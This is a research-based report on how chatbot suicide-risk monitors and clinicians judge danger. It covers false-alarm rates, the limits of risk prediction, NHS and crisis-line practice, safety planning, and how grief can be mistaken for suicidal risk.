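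Whether specificity is measured per message or per chat matters when comparing monitors. A specificity of 0.992 per message amounts to only 0.67 per 50-message chat. If 1% of such chats were dangerous and the monitor caught all of them, only about 3% of the chats it flagged would be dangerous, even though it is very reliable on individual messages.

The 33% figure rests on the assumption that a mistake on one message doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. That is doubtful for chats about grief or fiction, because whatever caused the filter's first mistake is usually still present in the next message. The widower is still writing about his wife's death, and the novelist is still writing in a character's first-person voice.

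Some indirect evidence suggests that such errors are systematic. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had each of four language models grade the same conversations five times. Agreement among each model's five sets of grades was between 0.92 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) gives an example of a consistent mistake. A language model used as a judge marked 55 of 65 chatbot replies as needing a crisis resource, although all 65 already contained one. When asked only to extract facts, the same model found the resource in 54 of those 55. The judge's verdicts were the same in all three runs, but this was expected because the researchers had turned off the model's randomness.

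Neither study measured how errors cluster within a chat. But if errors depend on the text more than on chance, similar messages should tend to produce similar errors.

An invented example shows what clustering would do. Suppose 5% of harmless chats are about death, and the filter wrongly flags 14.1% of the messages in them, as it did with NVIDIA's harmless messages. In all other harmless chats it wrongly flags 0.1%. The average is still 0.8%, so a developer would still measure a specificity of 0.992. In chats of 50 messages, the results would be:

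| Harmless chats | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| About death (5%) | Over 99% | 7 |
| Other (95%) | 5% | 0.05 |
| All | 10% | 0.4 |

Clustering lowers the share of harmless chats with a false alarm from 33% to about 10%, but almost every mourner would be flagged, on average seven times. Running the same model again would do little to help them, because it would probably make the same mistake.

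### The Ash audit

The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash avoids some of these problems because the conversations were real and the researchers judged each one as a whole. But it needs careful reading because it involved three detectors, two of which are part of Ash. The chatbot itself is trained to notice risk and give out crisis contacts such as 988, the US crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages. Its fast model picks out possible signs of risk, a slower language model checks them, and the app shows a crisis banner if the slower model confirms the risk.

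The third detector was a language model that Stamatis and colleagues used only for the audit. Its specificity was 99.2%, and 6 of its 11 flags were real. That specificity is close to Verily's but much more impressive, because the model made one decision per conversation, so its errors did not build up from message to message.

With only six real cases, the PPV is uncertain, as is the sensitivity. The 95% interval for PPV runs from about 23% to 83%, so the share of alarms that are false could plausibly be as low as one in five or as high as three in four. The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 98.1% to 99.7%. The base rate of 1% could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%. If only one conversation in a thousand contained risk, as may be true of a general-purpose chatbot, the same judge's PPV would be about 11%.

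The rest of the audit gives a larger but less tidy sample. In each of two months, the judge read 10,000 conversations four times. Clinicians then reviewed those that it had flagged and Ash's own classifier had not:

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 |
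| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| No suicidal thoughts or self-harm found | 231 | 33 |

At least 40% of the judge's September flags were therefore false (231 of 576), as were at least 15% of those in December (33 of 224). The true shares are higher if any of the unreviewed flags were false. Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold because the September setting produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Requiring three runs to agree removes flags that appear in only some runs, but not flags caused by a misreading that the judge repeats in every run.

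The audit was designed to find risk that the classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 such conversations, and the chatbot had given out crisis contacts in 77 of them. But nobody reviewed the conversations that the classifier flagged, so the paper does not show how often Ash's users saw a crisis banner they did not need, which is the false alarm that matters for a mourner. All the users had agreed to share their conversations for research, and they may differ from users who had not.

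### What counted as harmless

Verily's specificity of 0.992 comes from 900 harmless messages about matters such as appointments, insurance and billing, test results, diet and picking up medication. These should be easy for a suicide filter to tell from a crisis, so the figure is little evidence of how often the filter would raise a false alarm about the widower or the novelist.

The drop to 0.859 on NVIDIA's messages may be a better guide, because those harmless messages were at least related to mental health. NVIDIA's set also differed from the other in other ways, such as having longer messages on average, so the subject may not account for the whole drop. Still, each of the three filters wrongly flagged between 10% and 14% of the harmless messages in NVIDIA's set.

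*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases. Mental health professionals labelled Reddit posts, some from forums about suicide and self-harm and others from forums about depression and loneliness. They labelled 186 of the 600 test posts "no crisis", a label that even a post from a suicide forum could receive. In one of the 186, the writer described severe withdrawal from antidepressants, an earlier fear of harming themselves, and panic at taking any pill. The professionals read this as anxiety about medication with one brief mention of fear, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both labelled it as past self-harm.

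A monitor might make this kind of mistake with the widower's question about painkillers. But *CRADLE Bench* has no separate group of mourners or fiction writers, and it consists of single posts rather than conversations. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* reports even higher rates of false crisis alarms, at 28.4% for its language model judge and 48.1% for a set of rules developed with clinicians. These tests are too different from Verily's to rank against it, but they suggest that we shouldn't assume a false-alarm rate below 1% on difficult material.

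The instructions for the Ash audit judge address the problem more directly. Stamatis and colleagues told it that false positives are "deeply harmful" and listed things that should not count as risk, including exaggeration, past suicidal thoughts, questions about the meaning of life, and planning for a natural death. The list also includes remarks such as "I can't live without them", which might protect some mourners. Neither mourning nor fiction is mentioned. The judge was also told to look for "increasing darkness" over a conversation and repeated returns to themes of ending. It was supposed to check whether the user was moving towards death as a solution, but a long, harmless conversation about a funeral could show the same signs.

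No published test set appears to measure false alarms separately for harmless conversations about grief or for fiction. Guo and colleagues did measure unnecessary refusals in harmless conversations, but those conversations were built around possible misuse. *Empath* (2026) studies how emotions change during counselling, using 2,478 conversations tagged as grief from Crisis Text Line, a US service that offers support by text message. These could provide some of the material for a grief test, but clinicians would first have to read and label them, because everyone seeking support had contacted a crisis service and some may have been suicidal. By the same rule of thumb as before, even 300 harmless grief conversations without a false alarm would show only that the rate was probably below 1%.

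### How far clinicians agree

All these error rates are calculated as if clinicians' labels were correct, but how much clinicians agree on those labels varies widely with the material. Predicting who will later attempt suicide is a separate and much harder problem.

Agreement on Verily's messages was almost perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), as expected given that 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The Reddit posts in *CRADLE Bench* were harder to label. In three practice rounds of 60 posts each, pairs of clinicians scored 0.62, 0.46 and 0.73 for agreement on whether a post contained no crisis. In the third round, they scored above 0.9 on whether a post expressed current suicidal thoughts, active or passive. The samples are small, and "no crisis" meant ruling out abuse and assault as well as suicide. But false alarms are counted against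 the harmless label, which was less reliable here than the label for current suicidal thoughts.

Labels can contain as many mistakes as the filter makes. Two clinicians changed 55 of the 794 labels on NVIDIA's messages before the test, 26 of them from safe to unsafe. Without those changes, correctly flagging those 26 messages would have counted as 26 false alarms. Verily's filter raised 56 false alarms in total on that set.

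Researchers also differ on what counts as a crisis. Byun and colleagues count "I wish I were dead" as passive ideation, and so as a crisis. Stamatis and colleagues told their judge to flag a passing wish not to wake up only if there were other signs of risk. An alarm over that wish alone could be correct in one study and false in the other. Language models differ too. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models assessed the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. They gave the same answer on all but 204, yet one flagged 16.2% of the items and another 10.7%.

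OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, and it describes this agreement as fair. These percentages include agreement by chance. If half the replies were desirable, two clinicians answering at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71 to 77% would be only about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale that corrects for chance.

Bentley and colleagues got better agreement with a detailed scoring guide called VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians rated each one on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 after correcting for chance. A language model using the same guide agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common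 split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. The simulated users came from only ten profiles, and the clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, which had trained them to use the guide.

VERA-MH also rates missing a possible risk as worse than raising a false alarm. It rates a chatbot "High Potential for Harm" for failing to notice possible risk, but "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" for seeing risk where there is none. A chatbot could therefore raise a false alarm with every grieving user without receiving the worst rating for it.

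Clinicians with more varied backgrounds agreed much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight criteria after a 90-minute training session. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 (below 0.40 counts as poor), and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The differences were consistent. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Adding raters would not settle this kind of disagreement, and averaging the scores would produce a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

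## What do clinicians and crisis lines know about judging danger?

Predicting who will attempt suicide is much harder than agreeing on who is talking about it. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour over time. No broad category of risk factor predicted any outcome far above chance, and prediction had not improved in that time.

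This finding has limits. Five kinds of risk factor made up nearly 80% of the tests, and few studies looked at several factors together. The average study lasted nearly ten years, and only about 0.1% of the results came from follow-ups shorter than a month. The research therefore provides little evidence about whether someone is in danger tonight, which is what a counsellor usually wants to know.

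Some risk factors have very strong links with suicide. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,633 people who had died by suicide with 7,101 controls. The odds of suicide were about 13 times as high for people with a mental disorder and 10 times as high for people with a history of self-harm. But suicide is so rare that even a strongly linked factor can predict poorly whether any one person will die by suicide. If about 1 in 10,000 people in the general population die by suicide in a year, then in a group at ten times that rate, about 1 in 1,000 would.

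### Risk categories and scales

Hospitals have often combined several risk factors to sort patients into high and lower risk. Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, pooled 37 studies that sorted patients this way and then tracked suicides for an average of about five years. The studies covered more than 315,000 people who had received psychiatric care or had harmed themselves. Of the high-risk patients, 5.5% died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The high-risk group included 56% of the patients who died by suicide (sensitivity), and the lower-risk group included 79% of those who did not (specificity).

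Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will die by suicide. With that sensitivity and specificity, the categories would sort them roughly like this:

| | Die by suicide | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 206 | 217 |
| Lower risk | 9 | 774 | 783 |

Patients in the high-risk category are several times as likely to die as the others, but the categories are still a poor basis for deciding who gets care, because about 95% of high-risk patients survive and nearly half the deaths are in the other group. Combining factors also did little better than using a single one, such as past self-harm or hopelessness.

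Large and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the true figures may be worse. But some high-risk patients may have survived because they received more help, which would make the categories look less accurate than they were. The studies varied greatly, and none tested the informal judgements that clinicians make every day.

Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, statistical scales and biological tests. Positive predictive value was again 5.5% for suicide. It was higher for self-harm, at 26.3%, mainly because self-harm is more common. In the best-conducted studies, the self-harm figure fell to 16.1%, about the same as the share of all hospital-treated patients who harm themselves again, so clinicians learned almost nothing from a "high risk" label.

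Better tests would help less than one might expect. Carter and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, who imagined using a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a ward where 0.5% of patients die by suicide each year. Only a third of its alarms would be correct. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, about 2% would be correct.

Franklin and colleagues recommended a move to machine learning. Eight years later, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of such algorithms, covering 35 million records. Specificity was high, at 91% to 95%, but predictive values were only 6% to 17%, and the researchers judged the algorithms no better than the old scales. They also calculated how a good algorithm would perform in different populations,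 assuming it was ten times as likely to flag someone who would go on to harm or kill themselves as someone who would not. That ratio is slightly better than the pooled results.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

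A general-purpose chatbot is closest to the first row. Even a monitor that detected suicidal talk without error could not identify which of the people it flagged would attempt suicide.

Asking clinicians or patients to rate the risk may work about as well as using a scale. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a 2017 study of patients who had harmed themselves, in which most scales did no better than these ratings and some did considerably worse.

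### Why England's guidelines reject risk categories

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, published its current guideline on self-harm in 2022. NICE tells staff not to use scales, or labels such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home.

NICE's *Rationale and impact* gives reasons beyond inaccuracy. It warns that a label makes risk look fixed when it changes, and that services may deny people care because of a wrong score. The committee had seen services offer some treatments only to people rated "high" risk.

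The evidence behind this was limited. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared different kinds of staff, such as psychiatrists and mental health nurses, and found little sign that one group predicted repeated self-harm better than another. Neither compared using a risk assessment with not using one. The committee relied mostly on its own experience. It accepted that some clinicians find tools useful as a guide to an assessment, but decided that the harms outweighed this benefit.

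In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended the approach to all mental health practitioners in England. It reports that 17 people a day die by suicide in the UK, five of them in contact with mental health services, and that staff rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

That last figure is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. If staff rate 90% of patients as low risk, most deaths will probably be in that group even if the ratings are informative. If 80% of deaths were in that group, the patients rated higher would still be dying at 2.25 times the rate of the rest. The pooled studies are better evidence against relying on the ratings.

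In place of categories, NHS England wants practitioners to work out with each person what makes them more or less safe. This has three parts:

1. **Assessment.** The practitioner asks about suicidal thoughts, intentions, plans and past behaviour, and about what has kept the person safe so far.
2. **Formulation.** Together they write down the present problem, what makes acting on suicidal impulses more likely, and what makes it less likely.
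3. **Management and planning.** They decide whether anyone needs to act now, and make a plan for the next time the danger rises.

One example is Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and the hope of a new business help. A label of "medium risk" would include none of this, and Jamil's brother couldn't use it to judge when to worry.

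The widower's formulation might start with his wish to be with his wife. His anniversaries and the leftover painkillers could make him less safe, and his grandchildren could make him safer. NHS England asks practitioners to find out what people mean by vague remarks such as "there's not much point any longer", as his psychiatrist did with the phrase "with June".

### The case for keeping structured tools

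Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE went much further than its evidence allowed. They object that:

- NICE left out a large body of research on how well prediction models perform.
- Its claims about harm rest on the committee's experience. Services might deny care just as often when clinicians rely on unaided judgement, and nobody has tested this.
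- The committee decided that it did not need to recommend more research, despite having so little.
- NHS England extended advice about people who had self-harmed to everyone in mental health care without a new evidence review.

They contrast this with a 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicides. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also want models tested in trials before hospitals adopt them, and think a well-validated tool could supplement a clinician's judgement. Fazel helped develop one family of such tools, as disclosed in the article.

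Their criticism of how NICE reached its conclusion seems right. But the research on performance that NICE left out makes up much of the reviews by Large, Carter and Spittal and their colleagues, and it gives little reason to trust a score as a forecast. The point about denial of care is stronger, because even a bad tool could be better than what clinicians do without one.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because asking structured questions is different from using the answers to make a prediction. NHS England accepts specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans as part of a wider conversation, and allows practitioners to keep reminders for themselves. The Columbia scale's questions can help a clinician learn that someone has a method in mind but no intention of using it, which is useful to know now even if the level the scale assigns is a poor predictor of what will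 happen over the next year.

The most relevant warning for a chat monitor is that treating a low score as reassurance could lead the assistant to ignore something the user has just said, much as a hospital might send home a patient labelled "low risk". Using a high score to prompt a question may do some good even if the score is often wrong.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Danger is hard to judge partly because suicidal thoughts come and go within hours. Researchers study this with ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short questions on their phones several times a day. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports two such studies. More than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the one a few hours earlier by at least a standard deviation, a large change.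 Hopelessness and loneliness also varied and tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were strong, but they predicted the next change poorly.

Questions several hours apart can still miss most changes in suicidal thinking. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) added bursts of questions ten minutes apart to the ordinary schedule. The estimated duration of severe suicidal desire fell from 9.5 hours with the ordinary schedule to 1.4 hours with the bursts. Strong intent to act was even briefer. In another study, most people who had attempted suicide recalled that 30 minutes or less had passed between deciding to act and starting the attempt.

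Despite these swings, most studies lasting one to four weeks have found no consistent trend in average severity, according to Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023) in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation*. In *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics*, the frequency, duration and intensity of people's suicidal thoughts, as assessed in a careful initial interview, did not independently predict the course of those thoughts during later monitoring. People who felt less able to control the thoughts had somewhat larger swings, but the evidence for this was borderline.

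Some evidence supports watching for change. In *A pilot study using frequent inpatient assessments of suicidal thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues followed psychiatric inpatients who repeatedly rated their suicidal thoughts during their stay. Patterns of change in those ratings predicted suicide attempts after discharge better than information from admission did. However, this was a small pilot with patients at very high risk who answered the same direct questions each time, whereas a chatbot has only what the user happens to write.

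A rough calculation shows how little a chat may capture. Suppose that a person has one severe episode of 1.4 hours in a 16-hour waking day, and talks to a chatbot for half an hour at a random time. The chance that the two overlap is about 12%:

(1.4 + 0.5) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.12

People don't choose at random when to write. Someone who writes only when they feel desperate will look worse in the chat log than they are for most of the day, while someone who withdraws when desperate will look better. The man with the companion bot always writes at about one in the morning, so a monitor could follow him for a month and learn a lot about how he feels at that hour but almost nothing about how he feels at noon.

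A trend within one chat is therefore weak evidence about where the person is heading. Messages that get darker over forty minutes may reflect a mood swing that will pass within hours, though the person could still be in danger until it does. A calm ending doesn't guarantee safety either. Someone who disclosed a plan on Monday and chats cheerfully about football on Tuesday may well still have the plan. It makes more sense for a monitor to track lasting facts, such as a plan, a past attempt or a store of pills, separately from the person's mood, which it would need to reassess each time.

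Mood is even harder to read in conversations about grief. *Empath*, the study of Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, used a language model to label each message with one of 37 emotions. When a texter's message was negative, the next one was also negative 84% of the time. "Hopeless" was the most common label, at 25%, but "hopeful" came third, at 12.6%, and the two often alternated. The researchers grouped the conversations by how distress changed and found five patterns, including early resolution, late recovery and persistent moderate distress.

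A monitor that treated persistent sadness as a warning would flag a large share of these conversations, whether or not the texter was suicidal. The labels can also be wrong. All the texters in the study identified as Black, and the model sometimes misread African American Language. It labelled one message "hopeful" although the texter had written about being alone and hiding it from their children.

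### Does asking make things worse?

If neither a score nor a trend can show whether someone is in danger, the obvious alternative is to ask them. NHS England tells practitioners that talking openly about suicide often brings relief, and that asking does not put the idea into someone's head, which is a common worry.

Research broadly supports this. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. A later meta-analysis by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found a small reduction in such thoughts, of 0.13 standard deviations. That is too small for asking to count as a treatment, but it offers some reassurance that asking does no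 harm. Asking repeatedly also appears to be safe. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies that repeatedly questioned people on their phones, found no systematic worsening of mood or suicidal thoughts.

Most people in these studies had agreed to take part and expected the questions. A novelist who asks for help with a chapter hasn't agreed to questions about suicide, and might be annoyed to be asked three times in one evening. The studies don't measure annoyance or whether people stop confiding in someone who keeps asking.

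How a practitioner asks also matters. NHS England recommends starting with the idea that many people have suicidal thoughts, then asking whether this person does. It advises against "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invites a no, and "Can you keep yourself safe?", which makes the person responsible for their safety when they may not be able to manage it. "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" gives the person more room to answer honestly.

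People sometimes hide suicidal thoughts, often out of shame or fear of being hospitalized. Many people who die by suicide denied having such thoughts at their last appointment. The widower's psychiatrist was therefore right to keep seeing him after he denied having a plan.

### Safety planning

After asking, a clinician can help the person write a safety plan. The version by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown has six steps, which the person works through until one of them helps:

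1. Recognise the warning signs of a crisis, such as an anniversary.
2. Try things that have helped before and need nobody else.
3. Go somewhere, or be with people, as a distraction.
4. Ask a friend or relative for help.
5. Contact a professional or a crisis line.
6. Make the surroundings safer, for example by having someone else keep the medicines.

The last step is best done in advance, since it is meant to make the means harder to reach during a short-lived impulse. If severe states often pass in an hour or two, locking the means in a cupboard may help more than accurately predicting the danger.

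In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), Stanley, Brown and colleagues tested the plan with 1,640 suicidal patients at nine US veterans' emergency departments. Staff at five of the departments made a plan with each patient and phoned them afterwards. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients had suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care at the other four. That is roughly one fewer patient with suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and the calls.

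Neither patients nor hospitals were assigned at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls. A 2021 meta-analysis led by Chani Nuij pooled six studies of similar plans, with 3,536 participants, and found 43% less suicidal behaviour but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. This fits the purpose of a safety plan, which is to get someone through a crisis, not to cure its cause. A monitor that looks for less suicidal talk could therefore wrongly count a plan as failed.

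### What crisis lines do when danger is unclear

Crisis-line counsellors have to act on much less information than a psychiatrist has, often within minutes. The 988 Lifeline has traditionally had them start by asking directly whether the caller is thinking of suicide now, has thought about it in the past two months, or has ever attempted it. If any answer is yes, the counsellor then asks about the caller's desire to die, intent to act, capability to do so (including access to means, past attempts and intoxication), and whatever might hold them back.

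The Lifeline treats danger as imminent only if the counsellor believes the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves soon unless somebody acts. A wish to die is not enough. Even when danger is imminent, counsellors must use the least invasive help that will keep the caller safe. They first try to agree on a step with the caller, such as putting the pills out of reach, letting a relative come over, or taking another call in the morning. They send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the caller cannot or will not help keep themselves safe, including when an attempt is already under way.

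The Lifeline reports that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve emergency services. The share is much higher among the most dangerous calls. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls in which counsellors at eight centres had judged the risk to be imminent. The caller helped to make a plan for staying safe in 76.4% of them, and the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

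Even when trained counsellors believed a suicide attempt was close, they could usually find something the caller would agree to. But the figures come from the counsellors' own reports and cannot show how many of these callers would have attempted suicide if nobody had stepped in.

Samaritans, which runs the best-known helpline in the UK and Ireland, gives more weight than 988 does to the caller's right to decide. Its volunteers ask about suicidal feelings and will stay on the line with someone who intends to die. They normally call an ambulance for an adult only if the caller wants one or no longer seems able to decide rationally, with some other exceptions, such as to protect children. Samaritans hopes that people will talk more freely if they trust it not to send anyone. As a result, a volunteer may have to listen to a suicide that a 988 counsellor would have tried to interrupt.

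It is hard to say which policy saves more lives, because nobody has randomly assigned callers to each. Samaritans has endorsed NHS England's guidance, although the guidance lets an immediate risk to life override confidentiality. The guidance also warns that contacting others without careful thought can break trust and increase the danger.

Crisis Text Line has the different problem of deciding whom to answer first. An algorithm reads people's opening messages and moves those who seem most in danger to the front of the queue. The organisation has reported that the algorithm identifies 86% of texters at severe, imminent risk. That figure does not show how many people it moves up by mistake.

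Mistakes matter less here than in most uses of such a system because every texter still reaches a person. A false alarm makes someone else wait a little longer, and a miss delays help but doesn't prevent it. The volunteer then asks questions and can correct the ranking. Trained mental health staff also supervise the volunteers live, as *Empath* describes, so an unsure volunteer doesn't have to decide alone.

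### What a chatbot can borrow

A chatbot can copy the questions fairly easily. It can ask the widower whether wanting to be with his wife includes thoughts of ending his life, then ask whether he has a plan, whether he has the means, and what has kept him safe. It can look for the smallest step he will agree to before suggesting anything more drastic. It can also treat his answer as true for now and ask again if something changes.

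A chatbot has less information than a counsellor when it judges a user's reply. A telephone counsellor may hear slurred speech, crying, a long silence or another person in the room. Text counsellors lack these clues too, but they have supervisors and can arrange for someone to call back. An ordinary chatbot often cannot tell why a user stopped typing. The widower may have gone to bed or gone to get pills for an overdose. Safety planning in the veterans' hospitals came with follow-up calls, so its results may not carry over to a chatbot that offers only the plan.

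Crisis lines and chatbots differ most in who contacts them. Most people who contact a crisis line want help and expect to be asked about suicide, and many of them are in danger. If one in five had suicidal thoughts, about 97% of the alarms raised by Verily's filter would be correct, based on the better of its results, compared with about 6% for ordinary ChatGPT messages. Asking everyone about suicide at the start works well for a counsellor, but a chatbot that did the same would be asking millions of people who came for help with a recipe, a eulogy or a chapter.

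## When is talk of death an ordinary part of mourning?

Bereaved people often say things that would sound alarming from anyone else. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, an overview of grief across cultures, lists intense longing, loss of interest in life and withdrawal from other people as normal reactions in the first months after a death. Some of these feelings last much longer. Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, surveyed 1,062 bereaved people in Germany, for whom the death was on average more than eight years in the past. These are the shares who still had each reaction "often" or "always":

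| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Intrusive thoughts or images of the person who died | 30.7% |
| Longing or yearning for the person | 23.4% |
| Trouble accepting the loss | 23.3% |
| Feeling that life is unfulfilling or meaningless without the person | 12.6% |
| Negative thoughts about oneself, such as self-blame | 4.8% |
| A desire to die in order to be with the person | 3.7% |

Many mourners also talk to the dead person, hear their voice or sense them in the room. *The Phenomenology of Bereavement* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 to 70% of bereaved spouses have such experiences, and advises against automatically treating them as a sign of illness. A widower who writes that his dead wife spoke to him in the kitchen is therefore probably not psychotic, but a filter that looks for psychosis, such as Verily's, might flag his message.

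### The wish to join the dead

According to *Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Bereavement-Related Major Depressive Disorder in Japan*, the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 distinguishes grief from depression partly by what the person thinks about. In grief, guilt is usually about having failed the dead person, for example by not visiting often enough, and thoughts of dying are usually about "joining" them. In depression, people think about killing themselves because they feel worthless or undeserving of life. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* adds that mourners tend to still feel connected to others and feel that things can get better.

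The rule fits the widower's "I just want to be with her again", which a religious man might write because he expects to see his wife in heaven after he dies a natural death.

But the wish to see the dead person again can also be dangerous. Six people described it in interviews for *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide*, and for all six it had contributed to their intention to kill themselves. A woman whose daughter had died by suicide recalled thinking that suicide was a good option "because it means that I'll see [her] again". For some, the wish was especially powerful when they also wanted to escape their pain. Everyone in that study had lost someone to suicide, so they may differ from a man whose wife died of an illness.

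### How many mourners think about suicide, and how many die by it

Estimates of how many bereaved people have suicidal thoughts vary widely. In *Suicidal Ideation in Bereavement*, Molina, Viola and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies by cause of death and found rates of 9% to 49% after a suicide, 16.5% to 31.4% after cancer and 13.7% after dementia. They found no studies of bereavement after deaths from heart disease or accidental overdose.

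Much of the variation comes from who was asked, when and how. The 49% came from a question about whether people had *ever* thought of taking their life, even if they would not do it, so some may have had the thought before the death. The 9% came from a Dutch study, which found 26% two and a half months after a suicide and 9% at eight months, though the later figure covers fewer than half as many people. Among people who had cared for a relative with cancer, 12% had suicidal thoughts before the death and 16.5% after it, so bereavement was not the only cause.

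The review counts suicidal thoughts of any severity, so it gives no separate rate for passive ideation. The closest figure here is the 3.7% in Germany who often wished to die to be with someone, but it covers only one form of passive ideation, and mostly years after the loss. For comparison, *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness* cites pooled surveys in which 6% of Europeans aged 65 and over, bereaved or not, reported a death wish.

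There is better evidence on deaths by suicide. Mogensen, Möller and colleagues (2016), in *Death of a Close Relative and the Risk of Suicide in Sweden*, studied 31,059 people who had died by suicide. They compared how many had lost a close relative shortly before the suicide with how many had lost one in the same period a year earlier. If such losses had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. In the last week before the suicide, 48 people had lost a relative, compared with 14 in the matching week a year earlier, a ratio of 3.43. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of lasting traits, such as sex or genes.

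The ratios for longer periods depend on who died. An asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain.

| Relative who died | First month | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 3.64 | 1.79 | 1.21* |
| Child | 1.80* | 1.73 | 1.07* |
| Sibling | 1.33* | 1.14* | 1.14* |
| Parent | 1.33* | 1.10* | 1.08* |

A bereaved partner's risk of suicide also varies with how the person died. *The role of depression and use of alcohol and other drugs*, a Danish study of people who had lost a partner, found that 0.80% of those whose partner had died by suicide later killed themselves, compared with 0.39% of those whose partner had died of other causes. After adjusting for differences such as age, income and earlier psychiatric illness, the risk was 1.59 times as high in the first group.

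The widower lost his wife three months ago, so his risk of suicide is probably higher than it was before her death. Yet even among people who had lost a partner to suicide, more than 99% did not die by suicide during the study. A recent loss is a good reason for an assistant to ask a question sooner, but not to assume that the person is in danger.

### Grief moves back and forth

The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut describe two kinds of strain in bereavement in their dual process model of coping. One is the loss itself, which mourners deal with by remembering the person, crying and longing for them. The other is carrying on with life, which means taking on new roles and learning tasks the dead person used to do. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* gives filing taxes, shopping and cooking as examples.

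Stroebe and Schut call the movement between the two "oscillation". Mourners confront the loss for a while, then avoid it or attend to something else, then return to it. *Development and evaluation of the Good Grief program for young people* says that this movement is key to adjusting well under the model, which does not describe grief as a series of phases. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* notes that the switching follows no set order and that grief also rises and falls in everyday life.

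In a chat, oscillation could easily look like relapse. Suppose the widower talks about his wife's last night, asks how to use the washing machine, talks about the hospital, asks about his tax return, and then talks about the hospital again. A monitor that counted each return to the death as a worsening would record two setbacks, though he may be coping quite well.

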